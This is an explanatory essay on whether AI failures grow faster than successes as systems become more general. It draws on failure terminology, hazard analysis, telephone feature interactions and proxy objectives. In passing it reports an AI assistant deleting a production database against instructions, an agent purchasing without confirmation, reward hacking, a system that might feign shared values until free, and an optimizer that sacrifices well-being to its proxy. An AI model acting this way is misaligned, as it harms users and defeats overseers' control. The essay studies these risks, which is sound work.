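# Do AI failures grow in proportion to AI successes as systems become more general?

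## What is being counted

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do more things has more opportunities to fail. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, have not settled whether a system's failures grow in proportion to its successes, faster, or more slowly as it handles more kinds of work. The question has no founding text. Parts of it appear in safety engineering, software reliability and research on AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), and people in these fields often count different things as failures.

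### An office assistant

Suppose a small company installs an assistant to draft email. An employee types "tell the supplier Thursday works", the assistant writes the message, and the employee reads, fixes and sends it. A year later, the company also lets the assistant send the messages, edit files on the shared drive and pay invoices.

More general AI assistants are now consumer products. Meta's Muse sends email, books travel and makes purchases, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. OpenAI charges $100 a month for a competitor, dots, according to The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*.

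A success case is a situation in which the system does what its designers or users intended, such as when an email assistant asked to give a supplier Thursday as the delivery day does so. An error case is a situation in which the system does something else, for whatever reason. The assistant may be unable to read a scanned invoice. It may have the wrong goal, such as emptying the inbox, and answer "agreed" to everything. Or it may misread the situation and take a forwarded joke for an instruction. A failure mode is a group of error cases that come about in the same way. For example, if the assistant sent eleven messages to the wrong person last year because two contacts share a first name, those are eleven error cases of one failure mode.

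Capability is how hard a task the system can complete, and generality is how many different kinds of task and setting it can handle. The wider assistant has gained generality and perhaps no capability at all, since paying a 40-dollar invoice is easier than writing a tactful refusal. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, found that the two can vary separately in humans, other animals and machines. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty and take the area under the curve as its capability. They define generality more strictly than as the number of kinds of task an agent can handle. An agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty, however low, and nothing beyond. In an example from *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), agent A is perfect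 up to difficulty 5 and agent B up to difficulty 2. Both get the highest possible score for generality, but A is more capable.

Two more terms describe the assistant's contact with the world. Sensing is everything through which a system receives information about its surroundings, from cameras to files and web pages. Actuation is everything through which it changes them, from motors to software tools and accounts. Definitions of an agent have long paired the two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven such definitions from computer science. In one of them, from Russell and Norvig (1995), an agent perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. Another, from Wooldridge (1999), explicitly allows software sensors. Sensing and actuation can also widen separately. For example, a Muse user can let the agent read email without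 letting it send any. The drafting assistant was in much the same position, since it could read the mail but could change only the text in a window that a person would check.

### Errors, faults and failures

Engineers have more precise terms for what happens inside an error case. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines a failure as an event, the loss of the ability to perform as required. A *fault* (2015 entry) is an inability to perform that comes from an internal state, possibly one that dates from the design. An *error* (2024 entry) is a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true or specified one. A failure mode is the way a failure occurs, such as "does not open" for a valve.

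Suppose the assistant's invoice reader drops leading zeros from account numbers. That is a fault, and it can sit there for months. When an invoice with such a number arrives, the assistant computes a wrong account number, which is an error. If money then goes to a stranger, the assistant has failed. If it first compares the number with the supplier list and corrects it, the error ends there. (The OPC Foundation, an industrial-automation body, repeats a note from another IEC standard to this effect: errors do not necessarily lead to a failure.)

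Standards differ on the order of these terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a 2017 software-engineering standard in which the error comes first, as an erroneous state or a human mistake, and the fault is how that error appears in the software. Under either ordering, one fault can produce no failures or ten thousand. "Failure" is the engineering term closest to "error case", so counting faults is not the same as counting error cases.

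Error cases don't cover all harm. If the company's owner tells the assistant to send a hundred customers a demand for money they don't owe, and it does so flawlessly, those are a hundred success cases. Khlaaf argues that in safety engineering the intent itself can be the hazard, and criticizes AI researchers who equate safety with a system meeting its intent.

### Three quantities that come apart

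Arguments about whether failures grow tend to conflate the number of kinds of failure, the share of attempts that fail, and the expected harm. Expected harm is the sum, over all failures, of each failure's probability times its severity (the harm it does if it happens). Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) move between these within a few lines of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. They write that general AI will show a "superset" of the failures of narrow systems, which is a claim about kinds. They then predict that failures will rise in frequency and severity, but any of these three claims could be true without the others.

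The table illustrates this with imaginary figures for 1,000 requests to each of three versions of the office assistant. Each failed request falls under a single failure mode. An entry such as "60 × 4" means 60 failures at an average cost of 4 dollars.

| Failure mode | Drafts only | Also sends, edits and pays | The same, with approval and undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact in a message | 60 × 4 | 20 × 20 | 20 × 20 |
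| Wrong tone | 40 × 4 | 20 × 10 | 20 × 10 |
| Wrong recipient | – | 5 × 80 | 5 × 80 |
| File overwritten | – | 4 × 250 | 4 × 10 |
| Wrong payment | – | 1 × 2,000 | 1 × 10 |
| Request stalls while it waits for approval | – | – | 30 × 5 |
| **Kinds of failure** | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| **Share of requests that fail** | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| **Expected harm per request** | 0.40 dollars | 4.00 dollars | 1.20 dollars |

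The wider assistant runs on a better model and fails half as often as the old one, but its expected harm is ten times as high, partly because nobody now reads a message before it is sent and partly because the assistant handles files and money. Then the company adds an approval step for payments and an undo function for files. The assistant now has a sixth way to fail, and more of its requests fail, but the expected harm drops by 70 percent. Muse has something like the approval step, in that it asks before it sends an email or buys anything.

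Failures like those in the expensive rows have happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against instructions, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

In the middle column, one request in a thousand, the wrong payment, accounts for half the expected harm. A company that tested this version on 500 requests would have about a three in five chance of never seeing that error. It would then greatly underestimate the harm, though its estimate of the failure rate would be almost unchanged.

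Rabanser and colleagues keep frequency and severity apart for a related reason. Their safety score starts from the probability that an agent breaks a constraint, multiplied by the average severity when it does. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average would hide rare disasters. But their severity scale is coarse. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. In the middle column above, a wrong payment costs 200 times as much as a wrong tone. A scale like theirs can rank agents but can't show whether the worst failures are getting worse.

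The share of failed attempts also doesn't show which tasks a system fails. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The difference matters a great deal to the company buying one, because people tend not to check trivial tasks. Real systems also don't fail strictly in order of difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the performance of general-purpose systems as "jagged" and notes that systems that excel at complex work may still invent citations.

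### The growth exponent

A compact way to state the disagreement is the formula

E = c·S^a

where S is the number of success cases, E the number of error cases, c a constant that sets the scale, and a the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by S gives the error ratio, E/S = c·S^(a−1). If a is below 1, the ratio falls as successes accumulate. If a equals 1, the ratio stays at c for good. If a is above 1, the ratio rises.

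Let S grow from 10 to 100, and start each line with one error case, so that the error ratio begins at 0.1.

| a | E when S = 10 | E when S = 100 | Error ratio when S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The number of error cases grows on every line, even the top one, where it triples while the ratio falls by two thirds. So a growing list of AI failures is not by itself evidence for any particular value of a. We would also need to know how much the successes grew over the same period, and nobody keeps lists of successes.

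The formula also requires E and S to be counted in the same unit, which is harder than it looks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that their own list of AI failures could grow "almost infinitely", depending on what they include. If an auditor splits "wrong fact in a message" into wrong date, wrong price and wrong name, but still counts "drafts email" as one success, the error count rises even though the assistant hasn't changed.

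The choice of unit can even reverse the conclusion about the same upgrade. Between the first and second columns of the assistant's table, the kinds of work go from one (drafting) to four (drafting, sending, editing, paying). The kinds of failure go from two to five, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.66, since 4^0.66 is roughly 2.5. If E is expected harm per request instead, the exponent is 1.66. If E is the number of failed requests per thousand, it is −0.5. Two points do not establish a curve, and strictly only a count of error cases belongs in the formula. Still, two people could both do the arithmetic correctly and disagree about whether failures are growing faster than successes or dying out.

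### From narrow systems to general ones

The value of a determines how far experience with narrow systems carries over to general ones. Suppose the company logged ten success cases and one error case while the assistant only drafted, and now expects a hundred success cases from the wider version. If a is 1, it should expect ten error cases, in line with the old ratio. If a is 2, it should expect a hundred, ten times as many as the old ratio implies. If a is 0.5, it should expect about three.

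Much of the literature extrapolates in this way. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reviewed failures of narrow systems from 1959 to 2016, concluded that a system built to do some task will eventually fail at it, and predicted that failures would become more frequent and severe in proportion to capability. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, add that people give systems larger tasks as the systems become more complex, so failures have larger consequences. A failure today might be a joke that falls flat, while a later one might leave a power grid undefended.

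Khlaaf doubts that safety findings for one use of a system apply to another without a fresh assessment. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather, and aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, never aircraft in general. She wants each assessment to begin from an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. General-purpose models don't have one, and they have so many possible applications that she considers their overall risk intractable to evaluate. If she is right, both c and a could change when the assistant goes from drafting to paying invoices, so a value of a measured on drafting tasks might not hold.

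Published claims about the exponent are often imprecise. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states that the number of errors in a design increases with complexity "proportionately or perhaps even exponentially". These two answers are incompatible, and exponential growth, taken literally, would eventually outpace the growth given by any fixed value of a. Some claims put a close to 1, meaning that failures grow in step with successes. Others put it above 1, meaning that failures grow faster, or below 1, meaning that failures grow more slowly and the error ratio falls as systems become more general.

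## The case that failures grow in step with successes

Once the office assistant can pay the right supplier, it can also pay the wrong one. Before that, it could do neither. The argument for a growth exponent of 1 generalizes from cases like this. No single author has published it in full, but its parts come from forecasts of AI failures and from hazard analysis, the branch of engineering that searches designs for ways they could cause harm:

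1. Every ability to bring about an intended effect is also an ability to bring it about wrongly.
2. Each intended action has a roughly fixed number of ways to deviate.
3. A system cannot do harm that it has no means of doing.
4. So a system's possible failures and its possible successes expand together.

If every ability can misfire, there is at least one possible failure for each possible success. If harm requires means, a system can fail only through actions it can perform. These two premises still allow failures to grow at almost any rate, because an action might have two ways to go wrong or two thousand. Growth is proportional if each action has a fixed number of deviations, k. Then E = k·S, where S counts the kinds of action a system can perform and E counts the kinds of deviation open to it. This is the formula E = c·S^a with c = k and a = 1.

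The premise about means is the most intuitive. The drafting assistant couldn't send 2,000 dollars to a stranger, however badly it malfunctioned. Failures to act also fit the premise, because the assistant can fail to pay an invoice only after the company has given it that job.

But "means" has to cover both skill and access. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks if testers told it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so the same access would have let them do much less. People can also supply the means, since even a drafting assistant can misinform a customer if an employee sends its drafts without reading them.

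### Why the number of deviations might be fixed

Engineers who look for failures have worked with something like the second premise for decades, so it is less arbitrary than it sounds. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* traces one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. The current standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team divides a system into parts and writes down, as a set of properties, what the designer wants each part to do. It then applies a short list of guide words to each property. Each guide word names one type of deviation, and the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

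The standard gives seven basic guide words. The table applies them to the assistant's job of paying a 400-dollar invoice.

| Guide word | Type of deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | The intended thing doesn't happen | No money goes out |
| More | Too much | 4,000 dollars go out |
| Less | Too little | 40 dollars go out |
| As well as | Something extra happens | The supplier also receives the company's bank statement |
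| Part of | Something is missing | The money goes out but the ledger stays unchanged |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | The assistant bills the supplier for 400 dollars |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The assistant cancels the order |

Four more words cover time and sequence: early, late, before and after. For example, a payment sent before the goods arrive would come under "before".

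The list of guide words doesn't get longer as the system gets bigger. A team that studies a plant with ten times as many parts uses the same words about ten times as often. Teams may add guide words, but only before the examination starts. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British version of the standard's first edition, lists the same seven basic words. By then the method had spread from chemical plants to software, transport, medical devices and administrative procedures.

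A sceptic could discount this evidence for two reasons. The guide words are meant to stimulate the team's imagination, so a short list is useful even if there are more than seven types of deviation. BSI also notes that HAZOP examines parts individually, while a serious hazard sometimes involves several parts interacting, so counting a fixed number of deviations per part misses those hazards.

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), supports the premise more directly. It looks at the commands that a controller, such as a pilot or a computer, gives to whatever it controls. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

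- The controller doesn't give it, and that leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives it, and that leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". A command is either absent or present, and if it is present, any problem must lie in the command itself, its timing or its duration. HAZOP's "no" corresponds to an absent command, while "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" mostly describe commands that are wrong in themselves.

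The categories carry over to AI systems without much trouble. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a six-item version to systems built with machine learning, checking whether each action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the original four to a tool that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The hazards it finds include a model call that the tool never logs (an absent action) and a report that is emailed while validation errors are unresolved (an action in the wrong context). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the HAZOP words into another list of six, including "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", for reviewing safety decisions about advanced AI.

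But only the number of categories is fixed, and a category can contain any number of unsafe commands, including none. One of the handbook's examples is an automatic braking system on an aircraft. For its brake command, Leveson and Thomas list six unsafe versions:

- no braking during the landing roll
- braking during a normal takeoff
- braking too weakly
- braking unevenly, so that the aircraft turns
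- braking too late after touchdown
- letting go too early

The list for the crew's command to switch the braking computer off has three entries, and the duration category doesn't apply because the command has no duration. Both lists are presented as partial.

The number of deviations per action is only roughly fixed. The argument still works if the average stays constant as the system gains actions, but it might not. The brake command has more unsafe versions partly because it has parameters, such as how hard to brake and on which side, and each parameter can be wrong. The same is true in HAZOP, where applying seven guide words to a payment with four properties (payee, amount, date and account) gives 28 combinations to consider. Some are meaningless, such as the reverse of a date, and the IEC accepts that the choice of properties is partly subjective. If more general systems also perform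 more complicated actions, the average will gradually rise.

### Forty candidates and four hundred

Suppose each action has four deviations, one for each STPA category. A system with 10 actions then has 40 candidate failures, and a system with 100 actions has 400. The error ratio is 4 in both cases, and the growth exponent is 1. If the average instead rose from four deviations per action to six, the larger system would have 600 candidate failures and the exponent would be about 1.18.

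The failures counted here are candidates, and STPA does not estimate how likely they are, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the system fails four times for every success. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method. Braking during takeoff stays on the list even though the pilots might notice and switch the system off in time, as does a missing brake command on landing, even if the aircraft has a separate backup brake. Better safeguards therefore don't change the count, even when they prevent accidents.

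The number of candidates does measure how much there is to check. STPA turns each unsafe command into a constraint, such as "the system must not brake during a normal takeoff". If a company's assistant went from 10 actions to 100, the company would have 400 constraints to enforce instead of 40.

Actual failures can grow quite differently from candidate failures. Suppose the narrow assistant handles 1,000 requests a month and fails 100 of them, an error ratio of about 0.11. The wider assistant handles 10,000. If it fails 1,000, the ratio stays the same. If it fails 500, the ratio drops to about 0.05, even though the company sees five times as many failures as before. Both outcomes are compatible with 400 candidate failures, and in both the staff would correctly report seeing more mistakes than before.

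### Yampolskiy's prediction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has predicted several times that AI failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious. He made the prediction in a paper with Spellchecker and repeated it in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy 2018). In a popular version from 2020, Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, he predicts that both frequency and seriousness will increase "proportionate to AIs' capability".

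His rule that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it closely resembles the first premise, and he uses it to forecast that each new ability will bring its own failure. Software that writes jokes will sometimes write unfunny ones, sarcasm detectors will mistake sarcasm for sincerity, and a robot exploring Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. He also expects general AI to produce failures that come from combinations of narrow ones, which goes beyond the proportional argument.

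The evidence for the prediction is a historical list of AI failures. The Mind Matters version has 20 entries, from a "General Problem Solver" that couldn't solve real-world problems in 1959 to a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. Yampolskiy sees an exponential trend in the list. Four entries date from before 1984, none from 1984 to 2009, three from 2010 to 2013, and 13 from 2015 and 2016 alone.

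A list of past AI failures can show that certain kinds of failure are possible and that new abilities keep bringing new kinds. For example, automated email responders produced inappropriate replies, and an AI beauty judge gave dark-skinned contestants lower ratings.

Yampolskiy's list can't be used to measure how often AI systems fail. It counts new kinds of failure and includes only the first occurrence of each, so a thousand abusive chatbots would make one entry. It also doesn't record how many tasks AI systems got right, and far more people used AI in 2016 than in 1977, when the only entry is a program whose stories came out wrong. Recent failures are also easier to find than old ones, which would make the last few years look worse on any such list.

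The evidence on seriousness is thinner still. Scott and Yampolskiy describe the 2018 timeline, which has several dozen entries, as showing an exponential rise in severity as well as frequency. The shorter list doesn't look like that. One of its most alarming entries is a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, while the entries for 2016 include a fatal car crash but also a Go program that lost a game. (Yampolskiy's warning that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be catastrophic is a separate argument about severity.)

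The definitions are also a problem. Scott and Yampolskiy deliberately include a wide range of cases, because people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. They count Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure, though they acknowledge that it works exactly as intended. A list that includes such harmful successes could grow even if AI systems never did anything unintended.

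So the prediction could come true for almost any growth exponent, and a rising count of incidents since 2018 would not settle whether failures grow in proportion to successes. To support that claim, Yampolskiy would need to count successes as well as failures. The later *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) instead examines the properties of systems near accidents, which may help prevent failures but does not provide a ratio of failures to successes.

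### Does each new context add more failures?

An engineer might object that the number of deviations per action is not fixed, because under STPA a command is unsafe only in a particular context. Thomas (2025) gives the example, in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, of a computer that shifts a vehicle into park while it is moving. The same command is right when the vehicle has stopped. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe, so every entry has to specify the context. A more general system operates in more contexts, and if each one adds new ways for old actions to go wrong, failures could grow faster than actions.

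But adding contexts also adds successes. In each context there is a right thing to do with the brake, which may be to leave it alone, and a few ways to get it wrong. During a landing, the system should brake, and it can fail by braking too late, too weakly or not at all. During a normal takeoff, it should do nothing, and it fails if it brakes. If we count failures by action and context, we have to count successes the same way, and the ratio stays at a few failures per success. The ratio might even fall, since there are fewer ways to fail when the right action is to do nothing.

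The arithmetic works, but it depends on counting the cases where the automatic brake correctly stays off, such as during takeoff, as successes. These cases do meet the definition of a success, since the brake does what its designers intended. But a buyer who wants to know how many failures come with each useful job could reasonably refuse to count them. If only useful braking counts, each new context in which the brake should stay off adds a possible failure and no success, so the ratio of failures to successes rises.

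### Abilities nobody intended

A general AI model can also do things that nobody planned. Hazard analysis starts from a description of the design, and BSI warns that HAZOP ignores any activity missing from that description. That gap may be small for a chemical plant, where every pipe is in the drawings, but it is larger for an AI model that picks up abilities during training. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. An engineer who listed the intended actions, with four deviations for each, could easily have left out "breaks into a network", and the model's possible failures would then extend well beyond the list.

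A defender of the proportional argument can answer that the third premise covers whatever a system has the means to do, including things its designers didn't plan, and that unplanned abilities can produce successes too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group called Glasswing, which includes Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities in their own code before such models became widely available. When a Glasswing member uses the model to find and fix a flaw, that success depends on the same skill that an attacker would want.

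This answer has two weaknesses. First, an unplanned ability can cause failures as soon as it exists, but it produces intended successes only after somebody discovers it and finds a use for it. Second, nobody has shown that unplanned abilities grow in proportion to planned ones. If they grow faster, failures will also grow faster than the planned abilities, and will stay in proportion only to a later count that includes the unplanned ones.

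*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to this problem. It adds a class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Traditional STPA doesn't typically consider these scenarios because it assumes that a system's capabilities are fixed. For the office assistant, that would mean reviewing the list of actions whenever the developer updates the model, even if the company hasn't given the assistant any new jobs.

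## The case that failures grow faster

Suppose the office assistant sends every invoice above 1,000 dollars to a manager for approval. It also has a holiday mode, in which it approves requests on behalf of anyone who is away. Each feature works as intended on its own, but when the manager goes on holiday, the assistant approves its own large payments.

An interaction fault is a failure that appears only when two or more parts or conditions, each harmless alone, occur together. An engineer who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong. Interaction faults are the simplest reason to expect a growth exponent above 1, because there are far more combinations of features than features. Two other arguments also support an exponent above 1. One is that ambitious tasks have many requirements, and a result can fail by missing any of them. The other is that a powerful system can do great damage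 if its goal leaves something out. A reader can accept any of these arguments and reject the other two.

### Counting pairs

A system with k features has k(k−1)/2 pairs of features, because each feature can pair with k − 1 others and multiplying k by k − 1 counts every pair twice.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

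Doubling the number of features multiplies the number of pairs by 4.2. If E counts pairs and S counts features, the growth exponent between the two rows is about 2.08, and it approaches 2 for larger systems. For groups of three, the exponent is about 3.2. The last column grows exponentially, since each new feature roughly doubles it.

Like the candidate failures in a hazard analysis, these pairs are only places where something could go wrong.

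### Telephone features

Telephone companies ran into this problem decades ago. Computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, which allowed companies to offer extras such as call forwarding. As Zave (1999) explains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, features are popular because they are easy to add, but each one can change how the others behave. Her examples include:

- Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb doesn't apply to forwarded calls.
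- Call Blocking keeps an unwelcome caller from getting through. The unanswered call then triggers Voice Mail, so the caller leaves an unwelcome message.
- Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his email address. He also sets up an automatic vacation reply, which goes out from his real address and reveals who he is.

Zave also describes five features that a customer should be able to use in any combination: Voice Mail, Parallel Ringing, Quiet Time, Call Blocking and Selective Call Forwarding. Five features make ten pairs, and her examples of what might go wrong cover four of those pairs. She chose the examples as illustrations, so four in ten isn't a measured rate, but harmful pairs don't seem to have been rare.

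The formula misses some cases because a feature can clash with another copy of itself. Call ASAP, for example, waits until both people's phones are free and then connects them. If Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other, the two copies can start at the same moment, find both lines busy, and keep retrying at the same time indefinitely.

According to *About Feature Interaction*, the industry has recognized the problem since the early 1980s. A survey by Kuehn and a colleague (1998) called it a major obstacle to new services, and Bredereke (2002) wrote in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* that it had become a serious obstacle to adding features to telephone switches. Zave didn't expect internet telephony to help much. She lists eight common causes, such as callers with conflicting goals and features that compete for the same line, and thinks internet telephony eases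 only one of them.

Feature interactions were troublesome enough to hold back an industry. That supports the claim that they matter, but it doesn't establish an exponent of 2. Establishing that would require counting the harmful interactions in switches with different numbers of features.

### An agent's tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They count the separate respects in which an agent's work can be good or bad, which they call quality dimensions. Each tool adds at least one: did the agent use the tool correctly? Each interacting pair of tools adds another, such as whether the agent made proper use of one tool's output in the next. An agent with T tools then has at least

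T + α·T(T−1)/2

quality dimensions, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If α is 0.4, going from 10 tools to 20 raises the minimum from 28 to 96, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8. If α is 0.01, the minimum goes from about 10 to 22, and the exponent is only 1.07. With so few interacting pairs, an agent needs about 200 tools before the pairs outnumber the tools themselves.

Wang and Huang take this quadratic growth as an axiom. They argue that if no tools interacted, there would be little reason to give an agent several of them. That rules out an α of zero, but α could still shrink as the number of tools grows. If engineers designed an agent so that each tool exchanged data with only four others, 10 tools would have 20 interacting pairs and 20 tools would have 40, so interactions would again grow in proportion to the number of tools. Much of software engineering aims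 for this kind of separation, though the telephone companies' experience suggests that it is hard to achieve when every feature acts on the same phone call.

### Combinations that succeed

The best objection to the argument from interactions is that successes also come from combinations of tools. People give an assistant 20 tools because they want it to use them together, for example, to find a supplier's invoice in the mail, check it against the order and pay it. If we count pairs of tools that might fail together, we should also count pairs that might succeed together. Both counts rise from 45 to 190 when the number of tools goes from 10 to 20, so the exponent is 1 again and failures grow in proportion to successes.

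Zave's account supports this objection. She complains that most of the literature treats all interactions as bad, when some are helpful. For example, when a doctor calls a patient from home, one feature displays the doctor's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back later, another feature finds the doctor wherever he is. Neither feature could do this alone. Interactions can also prevent failures. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that the interactions that spread harm through an AI system also create opportunities for protection. In the invoice example, a rule that nobody may approve their own payment would interact with the holiday mode and stop the fault.

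A harmful pair of features, like an unplanned ability, can cause trouble before anyone has found a use for it. For example, an anonymous email service and a vacation reply can interact badly even if no user meant to combine them. If a system gains features faster than its users find uses for combining them, the harmful pairs could increase faster than the useful ones.

Some pairs are useful or harmful depending on the circumstances. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go on to Carol. If Bob is on vacation and Alice has borrowed his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary. A fixed rule for whether to forward the call again will get one of these cases wrong.

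So the exponent again depends on the unit. It is 2 if we count possible interactions per feature, 1 if we count them per possible combination, and between 1 and 2 if only some combinations are useful.

### Many requirements at once

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to arrange a business trip. The dates have to match the meeting, the fare has to fit the budget, and the hotel has to be near the client, among other requirements. If the trip has n requirements and the assistant has an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each one, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.9^n.

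| Requirements | Each met 90% of the time | Each met 99% of the time | Each met 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |

In the 90 percent column, the error ratio grows exponentially, from 0.11 with one requirement to 1.9 with ten and about 193 with 50. This can happen without the assistant getting worse at any single requirement or failing in new ways, because each added requirement is another chance to spoil the result.

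Similar reasoning appears in arguments about much harder tasks. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, describes projects on the scale of curing cancer as having an enormous number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed. (A capable system doesn't choose among them at random, so a tiny share of successful courses needn't mean a tiny chance of success.)

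The calculation depends on three assumptions, and changing any of them can change the result completely.

Accuracy might improve as tasks get longer. For 90 percent of trips with 50 requirements to be acceptable, the assistant could miss each requirement only about 0.2 percent of the time, a fiftieth of the original rate. If its error rate per requirement falls inversely with the number of requirements, the share of acceptable trips stays roughly constant. We would need to measure whether AI systems improve this quickly.

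The requirements might also not be independent. If every failure comes from booking the wrong city, the requirements fail together, and 90 percent of trips are fine however long the list is. But dependence can also make more trips fail. If ten requirements each fail on a different tenth of trips, no trip is acceptable. Requirements that compete for the same budget behave a little like this, because a hotel nearer the client can leave less money for the flight.

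The traveler might also forgive a few misses. Suppose a trip is acceptable if the assistant meets at least four fifths of the requirements. Then 93 percent of trips with ten requirements are acceptable, and 99 percent of trips with 50. Under this rule, having more requirements makes a trip more likely to be acceptable, because the share of misses becomes more predictable.

### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by a system that lacked only one of the many human values could be almost worthless. In his best-known example, a system that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible moment and repeat it forever.

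The 0.9^n calculation expresses this worry simply. If a good future requires 50 values and a system learns each with a probability of 90 percent, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of learning them all. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one value is vital, not that all of them are. If just five of the 50 were vital, the system would have a 59 percent chance of learning all five. That is much better, but a 41 percent chance of missing a vital value is still a serious risk to humanity's future.

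Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replies that Yudkowsky's example shows what happens when a value is missing altogether, and is little evidence about a system that has all the values but gets each slightly wrong. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person trying to write down human values from memory might leave out a value. A system that learned values from many examples might instead care slightly too much about satisfaction and slightly too little about joy, and Grace can't see why that would be a disaster. People's values also differ, so a small deviation might be no worse than putting another person in charge.

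I think the reply succeeds against the pass-or-fail version of the argument.

But this argument depends on AI systems learning values about as well as they learn faces. Grace herself says this could fail if there are too few training examples, or if a system pretends to share people's values until it is free to pursue its own.

### Leaving something out of the goal

Grace's reply also leaves open what happens when a goal does omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case with a mathematical model:

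- The world has L attributes that people care about, and more of each is better.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Formally, a cost function C rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- An AI system pursues a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. The proxy covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The system changes the world step by step until its proxy score is as high as possible.

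The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. True utility, the measure of what people want, is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

The table shows one path such a system could take, using illustrative starting values. Diversity and well-being start high, and no attribute can fall below zero.

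| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, and true utility climbs to 20, its maximum. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while true utility falls, and people end up worse off than at the start. The system reduces diversity and well-being because they use resources and add nothing to its score.

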